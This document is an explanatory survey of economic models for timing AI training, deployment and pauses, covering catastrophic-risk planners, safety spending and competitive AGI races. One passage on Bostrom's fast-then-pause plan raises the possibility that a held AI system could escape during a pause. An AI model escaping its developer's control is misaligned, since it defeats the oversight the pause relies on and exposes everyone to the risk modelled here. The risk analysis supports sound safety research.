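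A developer can use a trained model in its own research before releasing it to customers. The research gains therefore favour training early, but only revenue and data from customers favour releasing early. In a growth model that uses a single date for both, the research gains will appear to come from public release. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* separates the two dates when it considers catastrophic risk, and under many assumptions it favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Competition may also force a developer to release earlier than it otherwise would.

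### Firms that adopt AI

A firm that buys AI services can usually take progress as given. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* uses the Barnard's Star problem to introduce the question of how to plan for future AI. The comparison fits a small user, because the technology will improve whether or not that user adopts it.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice over two periods. A firm can deploy today's AI, wait, or run a small pilot to learn how to use AI before it commits. Deploying brings benefits now, but the firm can't recover the cost, and the system it installs benefits from only part of later progress. A firm that waits or runs a pilot can see the new technology before deciding whether to pay for it.

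Faster progress raises the value of all three options, but not equally. It favours waiting over deploying when:

firm's present skill × chance that later adoption will pay > share of later progress captured × skill after deploying

Suppose deployment would raise the firm's skill in using AI from 0.8 to 1, and later adoption has a 50 per cent chance of being profitable. The left-hand side is then 0.4, so faster progress makes waiting relatively more attractive if an installed system would capture less than 40 per cent of later improvements.

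The next table gives each option's value in Tewari's numerical example, where today's technology has a value of 1. The last column is calculated from the same equations.

| Expected future technology | Wait | Pilot | Deploy now, capturing 20% of later progress | Share of later progress that would make deploying best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | −0.098 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 73% |

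When the firm expects better technology, the value of deploying now rises, but the value of running a pilot rises much more, so a system has to be easier to upgrade to be worth installing today. Greater uncertainty has a similar effect. It makes waiting and pilots more valuable, because the firm can decline to invest if the technology disappoints, but doesn't change the expected value of deploying now.

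Learning on the job has the opposite effect. If deployment raised the firm's skill by 0.5 instead of 0.2, deploying in the first row would be worth 0.23, twice as much as the pilot. Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, chose these numbers to illustrate the model. They weren't estimated from firms' data, so they support the direction of each effect but not its size.

The best choice can change if the decision-maker produces the progress. In Tewari's example, a developer faces the values in the second row, but the technology reaches 2.4 only if the developer deploys now. If the developer waits or runs a pilot, the technology reaches only 1.4. Waiting is then worth nothing and a pilot loses 0.103, while deploying is still worth 0.016. The developer should therefore deploy, although an adopter should run a pilot. A developer that used the adopter's model would run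 a pilot expecting 0.726 and lose 0.103.

### Checking a timing model

To check a timing model, a modeller can start by dividing the hardware, software and spending growth in g into the parts that come from the developer, its rivals and its suppliers. A developer might produce almost none of its hardware progress, a third of its software progress and most of its budget growth. Averaging these three shares would hide the differences between them, which matter because hardware, software and spending each respond differently to a delay.

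The modeller should then calculate how each part changes during the wait, separately for a developer that runs experiments, one that serves customers and one that cuts its research. The results may differ by less than the uncertainty about the trends. Epoch AI's interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months is much wider than the gap between 4.5 and 5.7 months that results from stopping half of software progress.

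What ends the wait also matters. Sevilla and colleagues use a fixed deadline, Gottbrath and colleagues use a fixed amount of work, and Tewari uses a date on which the firm learns how good the technology has become. A developer's deadline might also come from a contract, a shortage of cash or a rival's expected release. If the rival uses the developer's published methods, its release date depends on the developer's research, and the modeller has to solve for the date and the research together. A developer without a deadline, a target or any loss from delay would wait forever, as with the choice between selling and research.

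## Choosing the pace when progress carries catastrophic risk

In the timing problems so far, a developer that moved at the wrong moment lost money or released a weaker model. Advanced AI might also cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. A developer would bear only a tiny part of that loss, so economists usually assume the pace is chosen by a planner who counts the whole loss. Some of their models take the growth rate as given, others let the planner choose it, and in a few it results from research.

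### Hazard rates and the value of a life

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over time gives cumulative risk, and the chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). A hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year for a century gives a cumulative risk of 0.5 and a 61 per cent chance of survival.

If the hazard rate stays at 0.5 per cent forever, cumulative risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If the rate halves every 50 years after the first century, later risk adds 0.36 to the cumulative total and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 42 per cent. Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

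Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare risk with money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US government agencies use figures of about this size.

### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In one version, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The planner chooses directly between two given growth rates by accepting or refusing the AI, and research plays no part in setting the rate.

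The best pace depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with the parameter γ (gamma). If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total well-being has an upper limit.

The next table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting in a simplified calculation of this kind. The calculation assumes that AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. It also assumes that people face a 1 per cent yearly chance of death and discount the future by another 1 per cent a year. In the last column, AI also halves the chance of death.

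| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

Jones finds a similar pattern. With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, but if γ is 2 or more, the cut-off is 2 per cent or less. If AI also halves mortality, however, risks of around 25 per cent can be acceptable even when γ is 3.

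Longer life changes the answer because it doesn't lose value as quickly as extra consumption. People who are already rich gain little from becoming ten times richer, but they gain a lot from avoiding cancer. For someone who cares only about staying alive, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad. A planner with a high γ should therefore consider AI's effect on medicine before its effect on GDP.

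### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival and growth of AI as given and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent.

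In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life in years of consumption

Effectiveness is the elasticity of risk with respect to spending. If 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent, effectiveness is 0.01. When the risk is 1 per cent and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of a year's consumption.

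Jones then solves the full model for a one-time risk of 1 per cent after ten years, assuming that spending can remove half of the risk. The best share of GDP to spend is 15.8 per cent a year, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large. Across simulations with many parameter values, the best share averages above 8 per cent, and spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile in most cases. These figures ignore future generations.

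But nobody has measured how well safety spending works. Jones assumes at baseline that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it would remove less than about 15 per cent, the same equations imply that the planner should spend nothing. The case for large spending thus depends on having safety projects that work, as well as on the size of the risk.

### Why faster progress can lower cumulative risk

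Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a planner worried about extinction cannot eliminate the risk by stopping technological development, because the world already has dangerous technology. They distinguish state risk, which comes from existing technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing more.

As a simple example of state risk, suppose that at today's pace the world faces a catastrophe hazard of 0.2 per cent a year for 50 years and 1 per cent a year for the next 50, after which better technology makes it safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of catastrophe is 45 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the more dangerous stage arrives sooner, but each stage lasts only 25 years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 26 per cent.

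Stopping today would keep the hazard at 0.2 per cent a year. The chance of catastrophe would reach 18 per cent after a century and 45 per cent after 300 years, and it would keep rising. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could still reasonably prefer to stop. Someone who cares about the very long run could reasonably do so only if stopping would later lead to a safer way to continue.

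A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, argues that the case for speed probably fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AI. If the hazard in the second stage were 5 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe during that stage would be 93 per cent at today's pace and 73 per cent at double the pace. Stopping for a century to find a way to lower the peak could be much better than either. The commenter suggests putting more resources into safety without changing the pace of growth.

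Wealth can lower the peak too. In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, technology grows at a given rate and makes the world more dangerous, but the planner can give up some consumption for safety. In the numerical example, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and giving up half of possible consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter. So if technology doubles and the planner keeps consumption unchanged, the hazard halves.

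A richer planner sacrifices more for safety because the sacrifice reduces well-being less. When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption halves the well-being lost by giving up 1 per cent of it, while the value of survival hardly changes. The planner therefore tolerates only half as much hazard after each doubling. If the hazard starts at 0.2 per cent a year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 10 per cent when consumption doubles every 35 years and about 5 per cent when it doubles every 17.5 years.

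The hazard can therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Expected growth also justifies stricter safety policy now, because it makes the future more valuable.

In their simulation, γ is 1.5, and the hazard is 0.1 per cent today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose the parameters partly for clarity, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

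### When faster progress raises risk or makes no difference

The argument fails if the hazard never falls far enough. In this model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1 and safety measures can outpace the danger from new technology. Otherwise a catastrophe eventually happens at any pace, and faster progress may bring it sooner. If the hazard in the two-stage example stayed at 1 per cent forever after the first 50 years, expected survival would be about 138 years at today's pace, 120 years at double the pace and 500 years if progress stopped today.

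It also fails if only the dangerous technologies speed up. Suppose a technology will carry a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe until governments finish building a safeguard, which will take them 50 years however fast the technology advances. If the technology arrives in 50 years, it adds no risk. If it arrives in 25, the world is exposed for 25 years and faces a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is perhaps the most important exception for AI, because developers can work on capabilities much faster than legislatures can write and enforce rules.

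Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up some technologies and slowing others may do more good than changing the overall pace. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that several years of such selective progress could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

A planner who coordinates everyone and reacts at once is also a strong assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which developers lock in the values of transformative AI before anyone realises that consumption raises existential risk, so society may never take the safety measures a planner would choose.

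Transition risk is the risk that comes with developing each new technology. If that risk is fixed, ten steps with a 2 per cent risk each give a cumulative risk of about 18 per cent at any speed. Stopping avoids the risk from the remaining steps. But if going faster leaves developers less time to test each step, the risk per step rises with speed.

The next table combines the two kinds of risk. Going twice as fast halves state risk and doubles transition risk. At today's pace, the first case has a state risk of 0.6 and a transition risk of 0.15. The second case has a state risk of 0.15 and a transition risk of 0.6.

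| Pace compared with today's | Cumulative risk, mostly from existing technology | Cumulative risk, mostly from new steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Same | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Twice | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Four times | 0.75 | 2.44 |

In both cases, some progress is safer than none, but the safest pace is double today's in the first and half today's in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high, but they have not shown that it is higher than the present rate of AI progress.

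Readers can easily miss the difference. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business site, quotes their finding that the safest rate is finite when risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. But it still tells executives to express caution "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking", even though slowing down is correct in the second column of numbers.

An objection to an early draft also concerns the size of transition risk. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suspected that halting growth would reduce the hazard almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. That is right if most of today's risk comes from current research, but wrong if most comes from things that would remain after a halt, such as nuclear weapons.

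### When research produces the growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare growth rates set outside their model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes two semi-endogenous models, Jones's from 2016 and Aschenbrenner's from 2020, in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. In such models, moving researchers to safety technology also slows ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner warned in an early draft that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies are much more dangerous and returns to research diminish rapidly.

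The second condition can be demanding. With the 2024 simulation's parameters, the hazard falls in the long run by 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent that technology grows. Steady exponential growth is therefore enough for survival, but if technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, survival requires k above 5.

With a constant research effort, the law of motion used throughout makes technology grow in the long run as t^(1/β), so the world would become safe fast enough only if β were below 0.2. Davidson and colleagues' value for general research is 3.1. With that value, the world could become safe fast enough if research effort kept growing, but not if it stayed fixed. AI systems that do research might supply that growth when human population no longer does. This is a real argument for developing AI, but it covers only the danger that technology in general creates. If AI adds a large danger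 of its own, these systems could leave the world less safe.

### Bostrom's case for moving fast and then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so many would die during a delay, even if the delay made superintelligence safer.

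If people alive today can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). Life expectancy would reach 1,400 years if medicine kept everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

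The planner in the fuller model chooses a launch date while safety research lowers the risk at a given rate. Like the 1/g rule for training runs, the solution compares the rate of improvement with the cost of delay. Bostrom's assumptions imply that the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(chance of death now − chance of death after success) / (chance of death now + rate at which the risk falls)

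A life expectancy of 40 years implies a 2.5 per cent chance of death each year, and one of 1,400 years implies 0.07 per cent. If safety research lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year (a continuous rate of 0.105), the threshold is 18.6 per cent. A planner who starts with a 20 per cent risk waits eight months for it to fall to that level.

The first two rows below use this rule. The last row is based on a different moral view, in which only the survival of civilisation matters. The only downside of waiting is then the background hazard, assumed to be 0.1 per cent a year in the table.

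| What the planner counts | Wait if the risk falls 10% a year | Wait if it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, 1,400 years after success | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Lives of existing people, 60 years after success | 11 years | 4.1 years |
| Survival of civilisation | 29 years | 7.1 years |

The strongest reply to Bostrom is that the planner should also count possible future generations, whose interests he acknowledges leaving for later work. Anyone who gives those interests much weight should accept decades of delay for a modest gain in safety. Supporting the same delay without giving them much weight requires explaining why the deaths during those decades matter so little.

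Other assumptions change the timing less consistently. A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the planner launches at once. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, the planner waits 1.1 years. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens delays.

Bostrom's opponents also disagree with him about the facts. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban because they think extinction is almost certain. In his basic model, if the initial risk is 99 per cent, the planner never launches when safety research makes no progress, but launches after about 16 years when research lowers that risk by 10 per cent a year. A ban is therefore compatible with the person-affecting view if one is pessimistic enough about safety research.

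The rule above helps explain why Bostrom often favours moving fast and then pausing before full deployment. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety research lowers it by only 1 per cent a year until the system exists. Delaying the system's development saves too few lives to be worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year once researchers can study the actual system, a pause of about 15 months is worthwhile and reduces the risk to 1 per cent.

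This plan requires a developer to hold the finished system safely while researchers study it. If the system can escape or someone can steal it, the pause comes at the most dangerous time. A rival may also refuse to wait. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### When safety research should wait for stronger models

Gan models a lab that divides its chips among customers, capability research and safety research, and compares early and late pauses. More capable AI speeds up capability research, and safety knowledge lowers the hazard of every later AI model. The state risk described above is the danger of operating an AI model, and the transition risk is the danger of building a stronger one.

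The value of one more month of pause is:

safety knowledge gained × cumulative risk still ahead − hazard of standing still

Without other effects, pausing early in development is better than pausing later. Early on, the current model is fairly safe, and new knowledge gained during a pause can reduce much of the risk still ahead. Later, little of that risk remains, and it is riskier to stay with the current model, which is now dangerous.

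Two things can favour waiting. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan proves that, for two pauses of the same length, the later one gives lower cumulative risk only if:

extra protection after the later pause > protection lost before it + extra hazard during it

Suppose building the next model adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, and all later development adds 0.4. Pausing for a year now would halve both, for a total of 0.25. Pausing for a year after building the next model would cut the later risk to an eighth, or 0.05, but holding that model during the pause would add another 0.05. The total would be 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2, so the lab should build the model before pausing. If building the next model added 0.3 instead, the total would be 0.35 for pausing now and 0.4 for pausing later, so the lab should pause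 now.

Gan's dated examples use a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development takes 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent. The lab pauses capability research for 12 months and moves the freed chips to safety.

| Productivity of safety research at the end compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Chance of catastrophe if the lab pauses at the start | Chance if it pauses in the best month |
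|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even when safety research becomes three times as productive, the lab should pause immediately if its early knowledge keeps its value. Waiting until month 9.2 is better only if half of that knowledge is also lost, and then by only three percentage points. In this scenario, pausing at all matters much more than choosing the best month. But the 75 per cent and the productivity of safety research are judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety work lowers the hazard.

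A limit on monthly risk can change the date of the pause. With the assumptions in the last row and a limit of 0.15 on the monthly hazard rate, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. Earlier pauses don't produce enough lasting protection for the final models, and later ones start after the lab has broken the limit. At a limit of about 0.05, no 12-month pause of this kind complies.

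A lab can meet the stricter limit by continuing to put most of its chips into safety after the pause. Computing power quadruples in a year in this scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat its development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's central case, this plan keeps the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent or less, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of services over five years.

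### Which work continues during a pause

The word "pause" covers policies with very different effects. The next table uses Gan's scenario with constant productivity and assumes that the lab later resumes the same path at the same speed.

| What the lab does during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Cumulative risk saved by a month's pause at the start | Month after which a pause adds risk |
|---|---|---|---|
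| Uses all chips for customers | 0.5 | 0.06 | 14.8 |
| Continues safety research as usual | 1 | 0.12 | 15.9 |
| Moves capability chips to safety research | 2.16 | 0.26 | 16.7 |

The first month is worth more than four times as much in the last row as in the first. If safety research produced nothing, every such pause would only add risk. Gan finds an exception when chips keep accumulating during the pause, because the lab then passes through later dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The exception would disappear if catching up faster made each step sufficiently more dangerous.

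Most of the planner models leave out at least one of the two rates that a pause changes.

| Model | What sets the pace of technology | What sets the pace of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2024 | The planner picks one of two given growth rates | No separate safety work |
| Jones, 2025 | Given | The planner's spending |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Given | Consumption that the planner gives up |
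| *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, basic model | The planner picks the launch date | Given |
| Aschenbrenner's early draft | Research | Research |
| Gan | Research, with a given growth of computing power | Research, which stronger models may make more productive |

Ignoring the link between new models and safety progress can lead to a badly timed launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and safety research halves it each year, but only because new models keep making that research more productive. A planner who applies Bostrom's rule with this rate would stop capability work for 2.6 years and expect the risk to fall to 3.4 per cent. If safety research without new models lowers the risk by only 10 per cent a year, the risk will still be 15 per cent when the pause ends.

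A planner can also launch too early by treating the rate of safety progress as fixed. Suppose safety research now lowers the risk by only 10 per cent a year because most researchers and chips are devoted to capabilities. A planner who takes that rate as given would launch after eight months with a risk of 18.6 per cent. If moving those resources to safety raised the rate to 50 per cent, a pause of 2.6 years would reduce the risk to 3.4 per cent.

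Someone who favours faster progress and someone who favours a pause may therefore agree on the equations but disagree about how much safety research depends on new models. A developer could test that dependence by giving the same safety problems to some teams with older models and others with newer ones, then comparing how much their solutions reduce dangerous behaviour in the newest model.

The growth of computing power also needs checking, because Gan's lab gets a year's extra chips after a pause regardless of what it sold or released in the meantime. If revenue from new models pays for those chips, the pause will slow growth in the supply of chips, and the lab will have less computing power for safety research when it resumes.

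A rule that stops capability research but lets safety research continue also requires regulators to tell the two apart. Regulators can detect large stocks of chips and distinguish training from serving customers, but Gan notes that this distinction will be harder for them to make. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may advance both safety and capabilities, so a lab could keep advancing capabilities during what the planner had counted as a pause.

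## Modelling a race when progress feeds on itself

The planner in the last section could pause without losing anything to a competitor, but a developer with rivals has to consider how far they would get during a pause and whether it could catch up afterwards. Many race models can't be used to work this out, because no competitor in them is ever ahead.

### What past effort does in race models

Economists first modelled such races to study patents. In *Market structure and innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that each firm's investment determines how soon it is likely to finish, and that the first firm to finish wins a prize. Completion dates follow an exponential distribution, so a firm that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in the next month however long it has been working. Suppose one lab makes the discovery at a rate of 0.3 a year and its rival at a rate of 0.2. The faster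 lab has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the race lasts two years on average. If neither has succeeded after five years, the faster lab still has a 60 per cent chance, and the race will last another two years on average.

Lee and Wilde's 1980 model is also what economists call memoryless, meaning that a firm's past research has no effect on its present chances. Reinganum describes both models as static because each firm just picks a level of spending. They therefore cannot represent a developer whose work today speeds up its work tomorrow.

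In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model a race in which experience raises a firm's chance of discovery. Suppose the race would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stayed until the end. The firm that started slightly earlier always has more experience, so it is the first to reach the point where staying is profitable even against a rival. The rival foresees this and drops out at once, so a tiny head start ends the race. The rival competes only if it can leapfrog the leader, such as by making a preliminary discovery first, or if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay.

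Models with several stages give a milder result. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a two-stage race and finds that the leader does more research than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up.

In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) finds that the follower eventually works harder than the leader. In this model, a firm's chance of discovery depends on its current effort and its accumulated knowledge. A firm that wins gains the prize but gives up the value of its position in the race, so the follower has more to gain from winning. If the prize is worth 100, a leader whose position is worth 70 gains 30 by winning today, while a follower whose position is worth 30 gains 70. Firms also work to add to their knowledge, and if returns to knowledge are increasing, the follower may work less than the leader early on.

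Doraszelski's example of a follower that fights back is the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date up from 2005 to 2003. Celera still finished a draft before the project did, in 2000.

In Doraszelski's model, a unit of effort adds the same amount of knowledge however much the firm already has. To represent AI research, a modeller would let existing knowledge raise that amount. The leader's effort would then achieve more than the follower's, so the leader would have a reason to keep working, and the follower might no longer work harder than the leader.

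In a third group of models, firms climb a ladder of technologies and choose their effort according to the gap between them. These choices also determine how fast the whole industry advances. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) develops the best-known version, which is more useful for studying whether rivalry speeds up growth.

### How a lead changes over time

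Consider two identical labs in which AI does all the research. One starts with an efficiency of 1 and the other with 1.1. Each lab's progress depends only on its own efficiency:

dA/dt = A^p

In the earlier notation, p is 1 + λ − β. Progress slows if p is below one and accelerates if it is above one. Time is in years. When efficiency is 1, its growth rate is also 1, and a year of growth at that rate would multiply efficiency by about 2.7. The table shows the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's.

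| Time since the start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 year | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 years | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| 1.8 years | 1.05 | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| 10 years | 1.02 | 1.10 | both infinite |

In calendar time, however, the lead stays at about five weeks in every column, because the follower takes five weeks to get from 1 to 1.1 and then follows exactly the same path as the leader did. In the last column, after 1.8 years, the follower has to multiply its efficiency by 3.5 to reach the leader's level at that point, but it still does so in 34 days.

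The right measure of a lead depends on what the lead is for. Customers compare the models available on the same day, so revenue depends on the ratio. A developer that wants to use its lead for safety tests has only the 34 days to run them.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If they are right, the ratio between two otherwise identical labs should currently be shrinking, and a lead that appears to be growing probably has a cause other than feedback, such as more chips.

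### Copying and unequal computing power

Spillovers help the follower more than the leader, since the leader has less to copy. Suppose the leader learns nothing from the follower, while the follower builds partly on the leader's methods:

follower's progress = (own efficiency)^(p − s) × (leader's efficiency)^s

A higher s means the follower depends more on the leader's methods and less on its own. The leader's proportional lead now grows only if p − 1 exceeds s. The next table shows the accelerating case (p = 1.5) after 1.8 years.

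| Spillover s | Leader's efficiency divided by follower's | Lead in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 34 days |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 8 days |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2 days |
| 1 | 1.005 | about 2 hours |

When s is 0.25, the leader's proportional lead is larger than at the start, but its lead in days has shrunk by three-quarters. An outside observer who saw only benchmark results would think the leader had more time to spare than before.

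Copying usually takes time. If a follower needs three months to reproduce any method, the leader can stay three months ahead for as long as it keeps finding methods. If efficiency doubles every eight months, that lead makes the leader 30 per cent more efficient than the follower, but if efficiency doubled every month, the leader would be eight times as efficient. A leader may therefore gain from acceleration even if it can keep each method secret for no longer than before.

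A follower with more computing power can overtake the leader. Suppose there are no spillovers, λ is 1, and the follower has 5 per cent more chips. Each year it does 5 per cent more research than the leader, so it gains about 18 days. If the leader started five weeks ahead, the follower overtakes it in just under two years, almost regardless of p.

What happens next does depend on p. With p at 0.5, the new leader's efficiency never gets more than about 10 per cent ahead. With p at 1, its proportional lead grows without limit. With p at 1.5, the follower overtakes after 1.86 years, just before the original leader's efficiency would have become infinite at 1.91 years. With 4 per cent more chips instead of 5, the follower would need 2.3 years to overtake, so the original leader's efficiency would become infinite first.

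The equations stop describing real labs long before that point, because developers need time to train each new generation. But the example shows why small differences in chips or dates matter much more in an accelerating race. It also matters where the extra chips come from. If customers prefer the better model and their money buys chips, the leader will tend to have more computing power as well, and the follower will rarely overtake.

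### Races to a dangerous technology

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016. Competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the best performer is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises this model by adding luck. Each of two states draws a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The winner deploys the technology, with a chance of disaster equal to one minus its safety level. A disaster harms both states equally.

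Better performance raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and the "decisiveness" of the race measures how strongly performance affects that chance. If a state is ahead by 0.1, its chance of winning is 52 per cent when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

Suppose both states know that they are equally capable, and each considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Their best choice of safety is 2 divided by decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 4, both choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. At 10, both choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If one state were ahead by 0.5 and both knew it, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.49, and the chance of disaster would fall to 58 per cent.

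States that learn about each other's capabilities may therefore relax if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information makes the race safer than private information does, except when decisiveness is high. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner.

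Both models fix capability before anyone makes a choice, so progress doesn't feed on itself. Feedback would change how much performance a lab gives up for safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a lab always gives up one unit of performance for each unit of safety. If one of the labs above, starting with an efficiency of 1, instead moves a tenth of its research chips to safety work that does nothing for efficiency, its efficiency after 1.8 years is lower than it would otherwise have been by 9 per cent with p at 0.5, 16 per cent with p at 1 and 72 per cent with p at 1.5. A race in which capabilities accelerate therefore puts most pressure on safety early, when a small sacrifice has the longest time to compound.

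Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

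They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain by achieving AGI, and above which they expect a loss but race anyway. For example, suppose four equal firms are racing, and AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 to the winner.

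A firm that withdraws while the others continue still bears the expected loss of 80. If it stays, it also has a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 60 on average, so its expected loss falls to 65. Every firm therefore stays in, although all four would do better if they all stopped.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can increase both its speed and its safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

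Total resources are fixed in this model, and the published summary describes no way for a firm's speed today to raise its resources tomorrow. With that feedback, AI systems that do research would increase every firm's resources over time. That might make a market with few firms safer and a crowded one more dangerous. But the number of firms would also change, because followers might drop out once they were too far behind to catch up. Regulators who waited for followers to drop out would be relying on feedback to reduce the number of firms before any of them reached AGI.

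### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines when one of two players will deploy AGI to stop the other from doing so first. If the leader's system is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss. That loss is part of the payoff from both leading and following, so it cancels out when a player compares the two.

Two thresholds follow if the follower gets nothing. V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, D is the cost of a catastrophe and π is the chance that the system is safe:

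deploy rather than follow when V > I/π

deploying has a positive expected value when V > (I + (1 − π) × D)/π

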